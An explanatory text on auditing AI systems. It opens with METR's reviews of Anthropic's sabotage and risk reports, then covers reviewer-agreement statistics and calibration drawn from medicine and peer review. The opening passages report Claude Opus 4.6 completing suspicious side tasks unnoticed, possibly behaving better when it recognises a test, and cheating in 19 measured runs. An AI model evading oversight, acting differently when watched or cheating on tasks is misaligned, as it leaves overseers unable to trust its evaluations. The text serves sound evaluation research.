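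The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR read another draft internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not stated clearly enough, in testable terms, what capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

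Some of the private answers affected METR's confidence in more than one way. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably worse. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

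METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its testers, because the model might recognize that a scenario was a test and behave better than usual. METR also knew of misbehavior that made it doubt how much the tests would catch. While measuring the models' capabilities, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, although its detection methods for the two were not identical. METR said it was more confident in the overall conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

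### The May 2026 review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, covers several kinds of catastrophic risk from all the company's models. METR reviewed the section on automated research, which is about the danger that an AI could speed up science or weapons development faster than society can adapt. Anthropic's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 cannot do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
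2. It therefore cannot fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so the model cannot automate those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field is therefore very low.

The evidence for the first step used to come from tests, but most of them had become too easy for Opus 4.6. On one internal set of research tasks, it scored 0.613. Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if the score had been below 0.6. A score above that threshold means that this test can no longer rule out the possibility that the model can do the job, but it does not prove that it can.

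Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees, which asked whether better tools and supporting software could make Opus 4.6 a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the published report, none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold of a probability above 50%, but the reviews describe a more complicated history.

| Stage | Probability under 50% | Likely or already possible | No direct answer |
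|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After Anthropic contacted the five | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As published | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic explained that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question again. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a negative one and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR called this inaccurate and rated it a significant issue. METR had also missed the error in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers. The mistake came to light only because METR kept asking about the survey.

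METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that even a corrected count would provide little evidence about the risk. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. If all 16 had privately believed the probability was 40%, which is far from very low, the result would have been the same unanimous "no".

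METR had several other objections to the survey:

- **Wording.** The title and opening lines told employees that Anthropic would use the answers to decide whether a stricter safety level applied. The crucial question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see".
- **Follow-up.** Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it had only summaries of the conversations.
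- **Judgment.** METR had run randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and these made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately. It was especially doubtful about predictions of what a model could do with better tools, when employees had spent little time with it.
- **Size.** METR considered 16 answers a weak basis, though it rated this a minor issue.

Even if 16 employees chosen at random had all said no, up to 17% of their colleagues might have said yes (0.83¹⁶ is about 0.05). A larger survey would narrow this range, but it would not make the employees' opinions more accurate.

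METR also found gaps in the argument that no survey could fill. A model could be dangerous without fully automating research, because progress could still accelerate enormously if AI systems did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also asserted, without argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably true but wanted evidence, such as comparisons of models with human experts in several fields.

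The ratings in the updated version of the review separate the quality of the argument from the truth of the conclusion.

| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |

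METR had seen more evidence than the public. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring whether AI progress was speeding up. In correspondence, Anthropic added examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes. This material made a low risk more plausible to METR, but not certain enough. METR was persuaded by evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests of the model and the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research.

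The months of public use came after Anthropic decided to release the model, so they could not have supported that decision. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the original report. Anthropic seems to have been right, but its evidence did not justify its confidence. A developer that reasons the same way about a more capable model may be wrong. METR's agreement does not extend to such models, and METR expressly excluded Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had introduced in April.

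The review has two versions. The original assesses the report as it stood on April 27. The updated one assumes that Anthropic will correct the account of the missing answer and add that the survey question allowed only "modest" improvements to the supporting software. METR (2026) advises readers to use the original. Because both versions are public, readers can see the problems the review uncovered as well as the repaired argument.

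Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the May review but did not use it, and it removed nothing from the review. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if none had appeared. In future, METR wants the company to be able to remove only confidential details. METR has also assessed risks from AI agents inside four companies, in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

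### What an argument review can establish, and what needs a test

To find out whether Opus 4.6 could complete a long programming task, METR had to give it such tasks and measure the results, because reading could not have answered the question. Other people can repeat a test like this, and a surprising score can overturn an argument that every reviewer found convincing. The DeepMind reviewers ran no tests of their own, so they could identify weak support for the claim about Gemini's stealth but could not say how stealthy Gemini was.

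A score, however, does not determine what anyone may conclude from it. Anthropic's threshold of 0.6 came from the judgment of the person who designed the tasks. The employees in the survey gave reasons why a model that passes might still be unable to do the job, such as its inability to manage a vague, week-long project. Someone has to examine the argument to see whether the score answers the question and applies to the system people will use. Reviewers of the argument can also uncover facts that no test of the model would reveal, such as the missing survey answer and Anthropic's mistaken reply about training pressure.

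Both methods can miss a safeguard that is documented but not running. In its February risk report, Anthropic listed filters that block help with biological weapons among the protections for its most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, as the company disclosed in its next risk report in August, the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on any traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms.

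METR had not reviewed the section on biological weapons, but even a careful reader could have found its argument sound, and a test of the filters could have shown that they worked well. To find the gap, an auditor would have had to list every way people access the models and check the logs for each to see whether the filters were running.

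## Measuring agreement between reviewers

A finding is a weak reason to hold back a release or blame a team if a second competent reviewer would not have made it. To learn how much findings depend on the reviewer, an auditor can have two or more people judge the same artifacts independently and compare their verdicts. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of artifacts on which the verdicts match. This share can be high even when the reviewers almost never agree about which artifacts are faulty.

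### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who pass nearly everything will usually agree, whether or not they read anything. Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce. The most common statistic of this kind is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here pₐ is the observed agreement, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of artifacts that each reviewer passes. The chance term, pₑ, is how often the two would agree if each passed artifacts at their usual rate without looking at them. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

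Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different chance term:

AC1 = (pₐ − pₑ′) / (1 − pₑ′)

pₑ′ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average of p₁ and p₂. According to Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, the two statistics coincide when half the cases are positive. As the balance shifts, AC1 stays closer to percent agreement.

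The difference can be very large. Suppose two reviewers examine 100 artifacts, most of them sound, and then another 100 that are evenly mixed.

| | Mostly sound | Evenly mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers pass | 85 | 43 |
| Both reviewers fail | 1 | 43 |
| Only the first passes | 7 | 7 |
| Only the second passes | 7 | 7 |
| Percent agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Kappa | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| AC1 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

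In the first set, each reviewer passes 92 artifacts, so kappa's chance term is 0.92² + 0.08², or 0.853. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.05. AC1's chance term is 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or 0.147, so AC1 is 0.84. In the second set, both chance terms are 0.5.

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that it tends to occur when one of the two verdicts accounts for more than 60% of cases, and recommends AC1 for such data. But AC1 can mislead an auditor, because it can be high even when reviewers guess. If both reviewers passed 92% of the artifacts at random, they would agree 85% of the time and have an AC1 of 0.83. The reviewers in the example score 0.84, which is only slightly higher.

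Each reviewer failed eight artifacts, but only one of them was the same, so when one reviewer found a fault, the other agreed one time in eight. In the evenly mixed set, the other agreed 43 times in 50. AC1 reflects the reviewers' agreement about most artifacts, while kappa reflects how little they agree about which ones are faulty. Since an auditor is looking for faults, the low kappa is the more useful warning.

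Kappa is also unstable when faults are rare. If each reviewer had still failed eight artifacts but they had agreed on three of them, kappa would have been 0.32 instead of 0.05. An auditor can get a more stable estimate by having both reviewers judge a sample deliberately weighted toward suspicious artifacts, and reporting that result separately.

### Criticisms of scientific papers

A large study of peer review shows the same pattern. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. People had written some of the reviews and AI models the others. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms. The results for the human-written ones were:

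| Question about the criticism | Number judged twice | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 470 | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Is the evidence for it sufficient? | 353 | 83.9% | 0.06 | 0.81 |

The scientists considered about nine in ten of these criticisms correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. The published figures imply that when one scientist called a human criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about one time in five. For AI-written criticisms, percent agreement was only slightly higher, at 87.6%, but kappa was 0.47. This implies that when one scientist called an AI criticism incorrect, the other agreed about half the time. The scientists were therefore much more consistent in identifying mistakes by AI reviewers than by human reviewers. AC1 barely reflects this difference,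 at 0.81 for human criticisms and 0.84 for AI ones.

Kim and colleagues treat AC1 as their main measure and describe 0.81 as "almost perfect" agreement. The label comes from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977, on which the kappa of 0.12 for the same judgments is only "slight". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their cutoffs were arbitrary, and Geijer and colleagues consider the scale inappropriate for AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had "moderate" agreement by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" agreement by AC1 (0.757), so a label alone gives readers very little information.

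Some of the scientists' disagreement may come from the questions they were asked. They had to mark a criticism incorrect if they had even a slight doubt that it was both true and clearly stated. Two scientists who both thought a criticism was true could therefore give different answers because one found it unclear. They also had no training session. They judged the evidence only for criticisms they had accepted as correct and at least marginally significant, so the figures for evidence leave out many of the criticisms they had already disagreed about.

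All these figures describe reviewers judging criticisms that somebody else had found. When people had to find the problems themselves, their criticisms overlapped much less. A second human reviewer of the same paper raised only about 26% of the first reviewer's criticisms. Two auditors' lists of faults in the same development file may well differ as much. The auditors may still accept each other's points when they compare notes, since each may have overlooked faults that the other found.

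### Ordered scores

Many audit rubrics use levels instead of a simple pass or fail. Ordinary kappa counts scores of 2 and 3 as just as much of a disagreement as scores of 0 and 3. Weighted kappa takes the size of the gap into account:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed disagreement) / (average disagreement expected by chance)

With linear weights, the disagreement is the number of levels between the two scores. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number.

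*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) tested such a rubric on software for running AI models. For each security control, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or limiting how often users can call a service, the assessor looks for evidence in a fixed list of files and gives a score from 0 to 3. Two assessors independently scored 15 controls in each of two open-source projects, which gave 30 pairs of scores.

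They gave the same score in 60% of the 30 pairs and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. Their scores differed by 0.43 levels on average. If each had assigned scores at random but at the usual rates, the average gap would have been 1.04 levels, so the linear weighted kappa is 1 − 0.43/1.04, or 0.58. Unweighted kappa for the same pairs is 0.41 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.73, so a report has to name its weights. Agreement within one level is also less impressive than it sounds, because random scoring at the same rates would have put 68% of the pairs that close.

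The two assessors disagreed mostly where a project's documents described a practice but no file showed it in operation. Their largest disagreement was over vulnerability scanning, which one scored 0 and the other 2. A project can describe scanning without any software enforcing it. The first assessor gave the higher score in five of the 12 disagreements and the second in seven, so neither was consistently stricter. They settled disagreements by looking at the evidence again together, and kept the lower score if the evidence was still ambiguous.

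With only 30 pairs, the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The researchers also chose these 15 controls from a list of 62 because evidence for them can appear in public files. Assessors might find it harder to agree on the other 47, many of which depend on internal documents and procedures.

### Larger panels

Cohen's kappa works only for two reviewers, while Krippendorff's alpha works for any number, even when some reviewers have skipped some artifacts. Alpha has the same form as weighted kappa, 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it calculates the expected disagreement from all reviewers' pooled scores.

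The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the artifacts:

ICC = variance between artifacts / total variance

The rest of the variance comes from differences in how strict reviewers are and from noise. The ICC has several forms, which can give very different results for the same data. A single-rater ICC describes the scores of one reviewer, and an average-measures ICC describes the mean of the whole panel. An auditor also has to choose between consistency and absolute agreement. If one reviewer always scores exactly one point below another, their consistency is perfect, but they will disagree about which artifacts reach a pass mark.

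Simplified, the advice of Geijer and colleagues on which statistic to use comes to this:

| Type of verdict | Two reviewers | More than two |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, or categories without an order | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered levels | Weighted kappa | Krippendorff's alpha or ICC |
| Numerical scores | ICC | ICC |

When nearly all the verdicts are the same, an auditor should also report AC1 and the counts behind both statistics. Geijer and colleagues suggest always reporting at least two measures, since none is perfect and they should support the same conclusion.

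### Three psychiatrists

Experts can disagree far more than the security assessors did, even after preparing together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses that four AI models gave to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practicing on other examples. They then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

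| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
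| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

Under a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and all the single-rater figures are below that. The pooled figure means that only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses.

The psychiatrists disagreed about every subject, and most about some of the most dangerous ones. On a five-point scale, their scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points on responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.57 on those about self-harm, compared with 0.46 on responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues emphasize suicide and self-harm, although the psychiatrists disagreed marginally more about responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.14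 points.

Unlike the security assessors, the psychiatrists disagreed in a consistent direction. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. The difference was largest for boundaries, the factor about whether a response makes an AI's limitations clear. On that factor, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4.

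In interviews afterwards, C said they gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, because an AI can't know how isolated a user is or what help is available nearby. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. More generally, A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. The third psychiatrist, B, gave more weight to whether it would encourage a person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make people close the chat. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances.

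The negative alpha for boundaries could come from a constant difference in strictness between the psychiatrists. If one reviewer gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, though neither had ranked any response above another. Jafari and colleagues instead take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others systematically scored it low. But the ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' rankings agreed a little. They differed mainly in how good a response had to be to get a high score.

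The interviews are strong evidence that differences of principle explain the scores for boundaries, but weaker evidence about the other factors. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows whether they would have given the same scores a month later. The panel also had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Jafari and colleagues present the result as proof that disagreement over principle can occur, and call for replication with other panels.

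### How many reviewers are enough

If reviewers' errors are partly independent, averaging their scores cancels some of the errors out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k reviewers from the reliability r of one:

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For the psychiatrists' pooled reliability of 0.269, three raters give 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269), or 0.525, as in the table. Solving for k gives the number of reviewers needed to reach a target reliability R:

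k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Reaching 0.8, a common target for important decisions, would take about 11 psychiatrists. For boundaries alone, it would take 42.

Even 42 psychiatrists would not settle the disagreement between A and C. The formula treats reviewers as interchangeable, so that a strict one and a lenient one both err around some correct score. Suppose half of all psychiatrists share A's standard and give a typical response a 4, and the other half share C's and give it a 2. Large panels will consistently average close to 3, which matches neither standard. The average also depends on who was recruited. A panel with twice as many psychiatrists who share A's standard as C's would average about 3.3 for the same responses.

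Jafari and colleagues describe averaging scores as a policy choice rather than a neutral calculation. They recommend that experts state their approach before they begin, and that evaluators keep scores from different approaches separate. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for human review or more cautious behavior by the system.

A better rubric could remove part of this dispute by splitting the question in two. The first question is whether a response states that it comes from an AI, a factual matter on which A and C could probably agree. The second is whether every response must include such a statement. This is a policy decision that the developer, a regulator or whoever commissions the audit can make before scoring starts, and readers of the audit can then see who made it.

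### The record in medicine

Doctors have judged one another's work for much longer than anyone has audited AI, and their agreement is often poor. Much of the evidence comes from "implicit" review, in which the reviewer reads a patient's record and uses professional judgment instead of a checklist.

*Peer review of the quality of care* (1997) compared judgments of process and outcome for 313 frail older patients at eight sites. The researchers randomly assigned 180 of the records to pairs of reviewers (two geriatricians, two specialist nurses, or one of each). Five of the outcome measures had a reliability above 0.40, but none of the process measures did. The researchers attributed the lower reliability of process judgments to reviewers' difficulty telling well-managed cases from badly managed ones, differences in strictness between individuals, and systematic differences between doctors and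 nurses.

Disagreement between reviewers weakens the case for process audits that rely on overall impressions. Mant and Hicks calculated that process data would reveal a difference between two hospitals in a few weeks, while outcome data would take several years. But their process measure was whether each patient had received a particular drug, which reviewers seldom disagree about. If an auditor asks instead whether a team managed its data well, disagreement may cancel much of this advantage.

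Reliability also depends on the kind of case. In *Profiling Quality of Care*, Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004) developed a structured form to help doctors rate care from patients' records on a six-point scale. Their published variances show where the differences in ratings came from. The last column applies the Spearman-Brown formula to these variances.

| Condition | Differences between records | Differences between reviewers | Noise | Reviews per record for a reliability of 0.8 |
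|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 46% | 9% | 44% | 5 |
| Diabetes | 46% | 18% | 36% | 5 |
| Chronic lung disease | 26% | 30% | 44% | 12 |
| Acute problems | 16% | 20% | 64% | 21 |

The same form was therefore about three times as reliable for diabetes as for acute problems. An AI auditor who has measured agreement on test reports should measure it again for agent transcripts.

Reviewers find it particularly hard to agree on whether a death was preventable. *Ranking hospitals based on preventable hospital death rates*, a 2019 systematic review of 23 studies, reports kappas of 0.10 to 0.50 for a single review, even though reviewers typically had one to three days of training and practice. The paper estimates that, at a kappa of 0.35, 8 to 17 people would have to review a death before a hospital could confidently change its procedures or penalize someone because of it. The Spearman-Brown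 formula also gives 8 reviewers for a reliability of 0.8 and 17 for 0.9.

Some of these kappas may be low because preventable deaths are rare, typically 3% to 6% of hospital deaths in the larger recent studies. The kappa paradox applies here as it does to rare faults in artifacts. But that rarity doesn't make it any safer for a hospital to discipline a doctor on the basis of an individual verdict.

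Agreement was somewhat better on whether treatment had harmed a patient at all, with kappas from 0.21 to 0.76. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a study of deaths in Dutch university hospitals, similarly found that reviewers could reproduce each other's findings of harm but not their judgments of whether the harm was preventable. Auditors of AI agents will probably also find it easier to agree on whether an agent caused harm, such as deleting a customer's files, than on whether its developer should have foreseen it.

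Studies can report similar overall rates even when their reviewers disagree about individual cases. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* describes a 2001 study by Hayward and Hofer, in which doctors examined the records of 111 patients who had died in seven American veterans' hospitals. They judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were probably or definitely preventable. These rates resembled those of earlier studies, but the reviewers disagreed about individual patients. A critical 2001 commentary from APSF, an American anesthesia safety foundation, suggested that some of the reviewers may have unconsciously wanted to play down medical errors, but still described the 6% as remarkably close to the 8% in an earlier study.

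Matching fault rates provide little support for the individual verdicts. In the example of 100 mostly sound artifacts, both reviewers would report a fault rate of 8%, even though they marked only one of the same artifacts as faulty.

Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) found that most estimates of preventable deaths in American hospitals relied on one to three reviewers per case, and warned that ignoring reviewers' errors can badly distort the estimated rate. Because nearly all the deaths were unpreventable, even a small rate of false alarms can inflate the count of preventable deaths, just as it inflates the share of transcripts that an AI tool flags for cheating.

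### What an audit report should publish

Readers should be able to recalculate the agreement themselves. For the first set of 100 artifacts, an auditor could publish something like this:

Two reviewers independently judged the same 100 randomly chosen test reports. Both passed 85, both failed 1, and each failed 7 that the other passed. They agreed on 86% of the reports, but when one reviewer failed a report, the other also failed it only one time in eight. Cohen's kappa was 0.05 (approximate 95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.28), and AC1 was 0.84.

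The report should also give:

- who the reviewers were, how the auditor chose them, and whether they had helped to write the rubric
- how the auditor chose the artifacts for double review
- separate results for each question, because a pooled figure can hide one on which the reviewers hardly agreed at all
- each reviewer's average score or pass rate, which shows whether one was consistently stricter
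- the verdicts from before any discussion, and the rule that produced the final verdict

Auditors can rarely have every case reviewed twice, but double review of a random sample is enough to estimate agreement. The English study *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* measured agreement among 67 doctors using a random sample of 486 cases from all the hospital groups involved. If an auditor sends only the difficult cases to a second reviewer, the measured agreement will probably be lower than agreement across the whole audit.

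The report should also name the exact form of the statistic. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* gives a reliability of 0.14 for one reviewer and 0.68 for the average of four. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 0.14 for one reviewer implies only 0.39 for four. The paper's two figures may come from different forms of the ICC, but 0.68 and 0.39 lead to opposite conclusions about whether four reviewers are enough.

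High agreement does not show that the reviewers are right. All 16 published answers in Anthropic's employee survey agreed, for example, but METR doubted that people could judge the question accurately. Geijer and colleagues distinguish reliability, which is consistency, from validity, which has to be checked against an outside standard. Evaluators of AI often have no such standard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists expert consensus among the substitutes it uses.

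Reviewers can agree because they share a blind spot. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, criticisms from two AI models matched in 21% of comparisons, against about 3% for two human reviewers. The instructions limited each AI model to the five most significant problems, which may explain part of the difference. Yet the scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI models' criticisms correct, compared with 92% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. An auditor who treated agreement between AI reviewers as confirmation would have accepted some of their shared mistakes.

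Assessors using the security rubric can also agree and both be wrong. Two of them can give a project the top score for vulnerability scanning because the expected file is present, even if the scanner has not worked for months. To measure accuracy, an auditor needs artifacts whose faults are already known from testing, from a later incident, or because someone planted them.

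## Calibrating reviewers and reducing bias

Calibration can mean that reviewers share a standard, so that different people give the same artifact the same score. It can also mean that a reviewer's confidence is accurate. If a reviewer says that each of 100 artifacts has an 80% chance of containing a fault, about 80 of them should contain one. A panel can have either kind of calibration without the other, since its members may agree on every score but all be overconfident, or may judge their own accuracy well but disagree about what deserves a pass.

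### Building a shared standard

Clinical teachers who watch the same student with the same patient often give different ratings, whatever form they use. *The do’s, don’ts and don’t knows of direct observation of clinical skills* attributes this to observers attending to different parts of the performance, defining competence differently, and relying on first impressions and recent cases. Outstanding and very weak work is easy to recognize, so most of the difficulty is in rating the work in between.

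Psychologists who study job appraisals developed a remedy called frame-of-reference training, which *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024) traces to a 1981 proposal by Bernardin and Buckley. It teaches raters an explicit standard for each quality they judge, whereas earlier courses warned them about common errors, with inconsistent results. As *Teaching raters to see* describes the training, raters compare examples of better and worse performance, practice scoring, receive feedback and discuss their reasons.

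For an audit of AI artifacts, the procedure might run as follows:

1. The organizers write down what each score means. For the hospital triage tool's test report, a 3 might require results for every age group, with the number of patients in each. A report that gives only an overall average might get a 1.
2. Experienced reviewers choose anchor cases, which are real artifacts with an agreed score and a written reason for it. Most should come from the middle of the scale.
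3. Each trainee scores several new artifacts alone.
4. The group discusses the scores, starting with the largest gaps.
5. Each trainee scores another new set alone. Rescoring the artifacts they have just discussed would mostly test their memory.
6. Every few months, the organizers slip old anchor cases into the ordinary work and compare the new scores with the agreed ones. A growing gap indicates drift, a gradual change in how someone applies the scale.

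Medical schools and insurers already use parts of this procedure. In *When less is more*, teachers rated a video of a student team independently, then discussed the items on which they differed most. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* recommends training in which all reviewers judge the same reports, both before reviews begin and periodically afterwards. Repeating the training is plausibly necessary, since *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that journal reviewers' performance declines over time.

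Discussion can also produce agreement for bad reasons, such as deference to the most senior person. The organizers should therefore keep the scores from before the discussion. They also shouldn't expect discussion to settle a difference of principle, like the one between the psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses.

### What training achieves

Training can quickly improve how people use a scale. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 75 American professors of public health to watch either an 11-minute training video or no video. The video explained the nine-point scale that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses for research proposals, on which 1 is the best score. The professors then read four short descriptions, such as "strong but has numerous minor weaknesses", and chose the matching score.

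Reviewers who had watched the video chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. Single-rater reliability (intraclass correlation) was 0.89 with the video and 0.61 without it. Experience made no difference to accuracy, although the experienced reviewers had served on an average of 19 panels and said they knew the scale well. Without the video, both experienced and inexperienced reviewers were too generous to weaker proposals. Grading habits may be one reason, since 50% is a failing mark in most university courses but the middle of the NIH scale means "good".

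This was close to the easiest possible test, because the four descriptions came word for word from the NIH's own definitions and nobody read a proposal. Sattler and colleagues call their result a probable best case and cite reliabilities of 0.2 to 0.4 in studies of full proposals.

A German program is closer to a real audit. The country's pension insurers employ doctors to check other doctors' reports on whether applicants are fit to work. They mainly rate whether the report's reasoning is coherent, using green, yellow or red. Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues (2018), in *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training*, designed a three-day course with a manual, practice reports and group discussion. After taking the course, 26 doctors new to the work each judged the same three reports. The researchers compared them with 19 doctors who had taken a less structured two-day course in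 an earlier project.

| | Two-day course | Three-day course |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the main question | 40% | 60% |
| Kappa | 0.12 | 0.39 |

The difference in agreement could easily be chance (p = 0.2), and the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to the courses. Strahl and colleagues also report a reliability of 0.37 from the earlier project, in which 19 doctors reviewed 260 reports. If that figure is comparable, the three-day course hardly improved reliability, and the 0.12 mostly reflects which three reports the researchers happened to use.

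*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) pooled studies of job appraisal, more than four times as many as an earlier analysis, and concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. But personal feedback may add little. In a randomized trial, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* found that reviewers who received a report on their own scoring agreed with one another no more than reviewers who received a general report.

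An audit organization can therefore expect a short course to teach reviewers its rating scale, but it should measure how well they agree on full-length artifacts before assuming that the course has taught them anything else.

### Scoring an auditor's confidence

A reviewer who writes "probably faulty" can claim to have been right whatever happens. A probability is easier to check. The usual measure is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. For a question with two possible answers, it is

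B = (p − o)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − o))² = 2(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability of a fault, and o is 1 if there was a fault and 0 if there wasn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Some authors leave out the doubling, so their scores run from 0 to 1.

Suppose an auditor reads five test reports and states a probability that each contains a serious error. The organizers then rerun the tests.

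| Report | Stated probability of an error | Error found? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Yes | 0.02 |
| B | 70% | Yes | 0.18 |
| C | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| D | 10% | No | 0.02 |
| E | 80% | No | 1.28 |

The average is 0.32. An auditor who said 50% every time would have scored 0.50, so this one did better than guessing. But report E accounts for four-fifths of the total. If the auditor had given it 60% instead of 80%, the average would have been 0.20.

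Auditors get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they actually believe. An auditor who believes that an error is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 by saying so, 0.60 by saying 100% to sound decisive, and 0.50 by saying 50% to sound cautious.

A good Brier score requires more than accurate confidence. Two of the five reports had errors, so an auditor who gave each one a 40% chance of having errors would have had perfectly accurate confidence and a score of 0.48, without telling anyone which reports to fix. To check confidence separately, the organizers can group judgments by stated probability and count how many in each group were right. This takes many judgments, because even if an auditor's confidence is exactly right, anywhere from 13 to 19 of the 20 artifacts they rate as 80% likely to be faulty could be faulty.

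### Feedback when outcomes are slow

Auditors can work for a whole career without finding out how good their judgment is. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether it rained, but an auditor who predicts that a triage tool will miss more strokes may wait years for an answer. If the auditor persuades the hospital not to install the tool, nobody ever learns whether it would have done harm there.

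Short-term questions can supply some of the missing feedback. For the triage tool, an auditor might state probabilities for questions like these:

- If we rerun the main test, will the result be within one percentage point of the published figure?
- Will nurses override more than 10% of the recommendations in the first month?
- Does the experiment log contain a failed test that the report leaves out?

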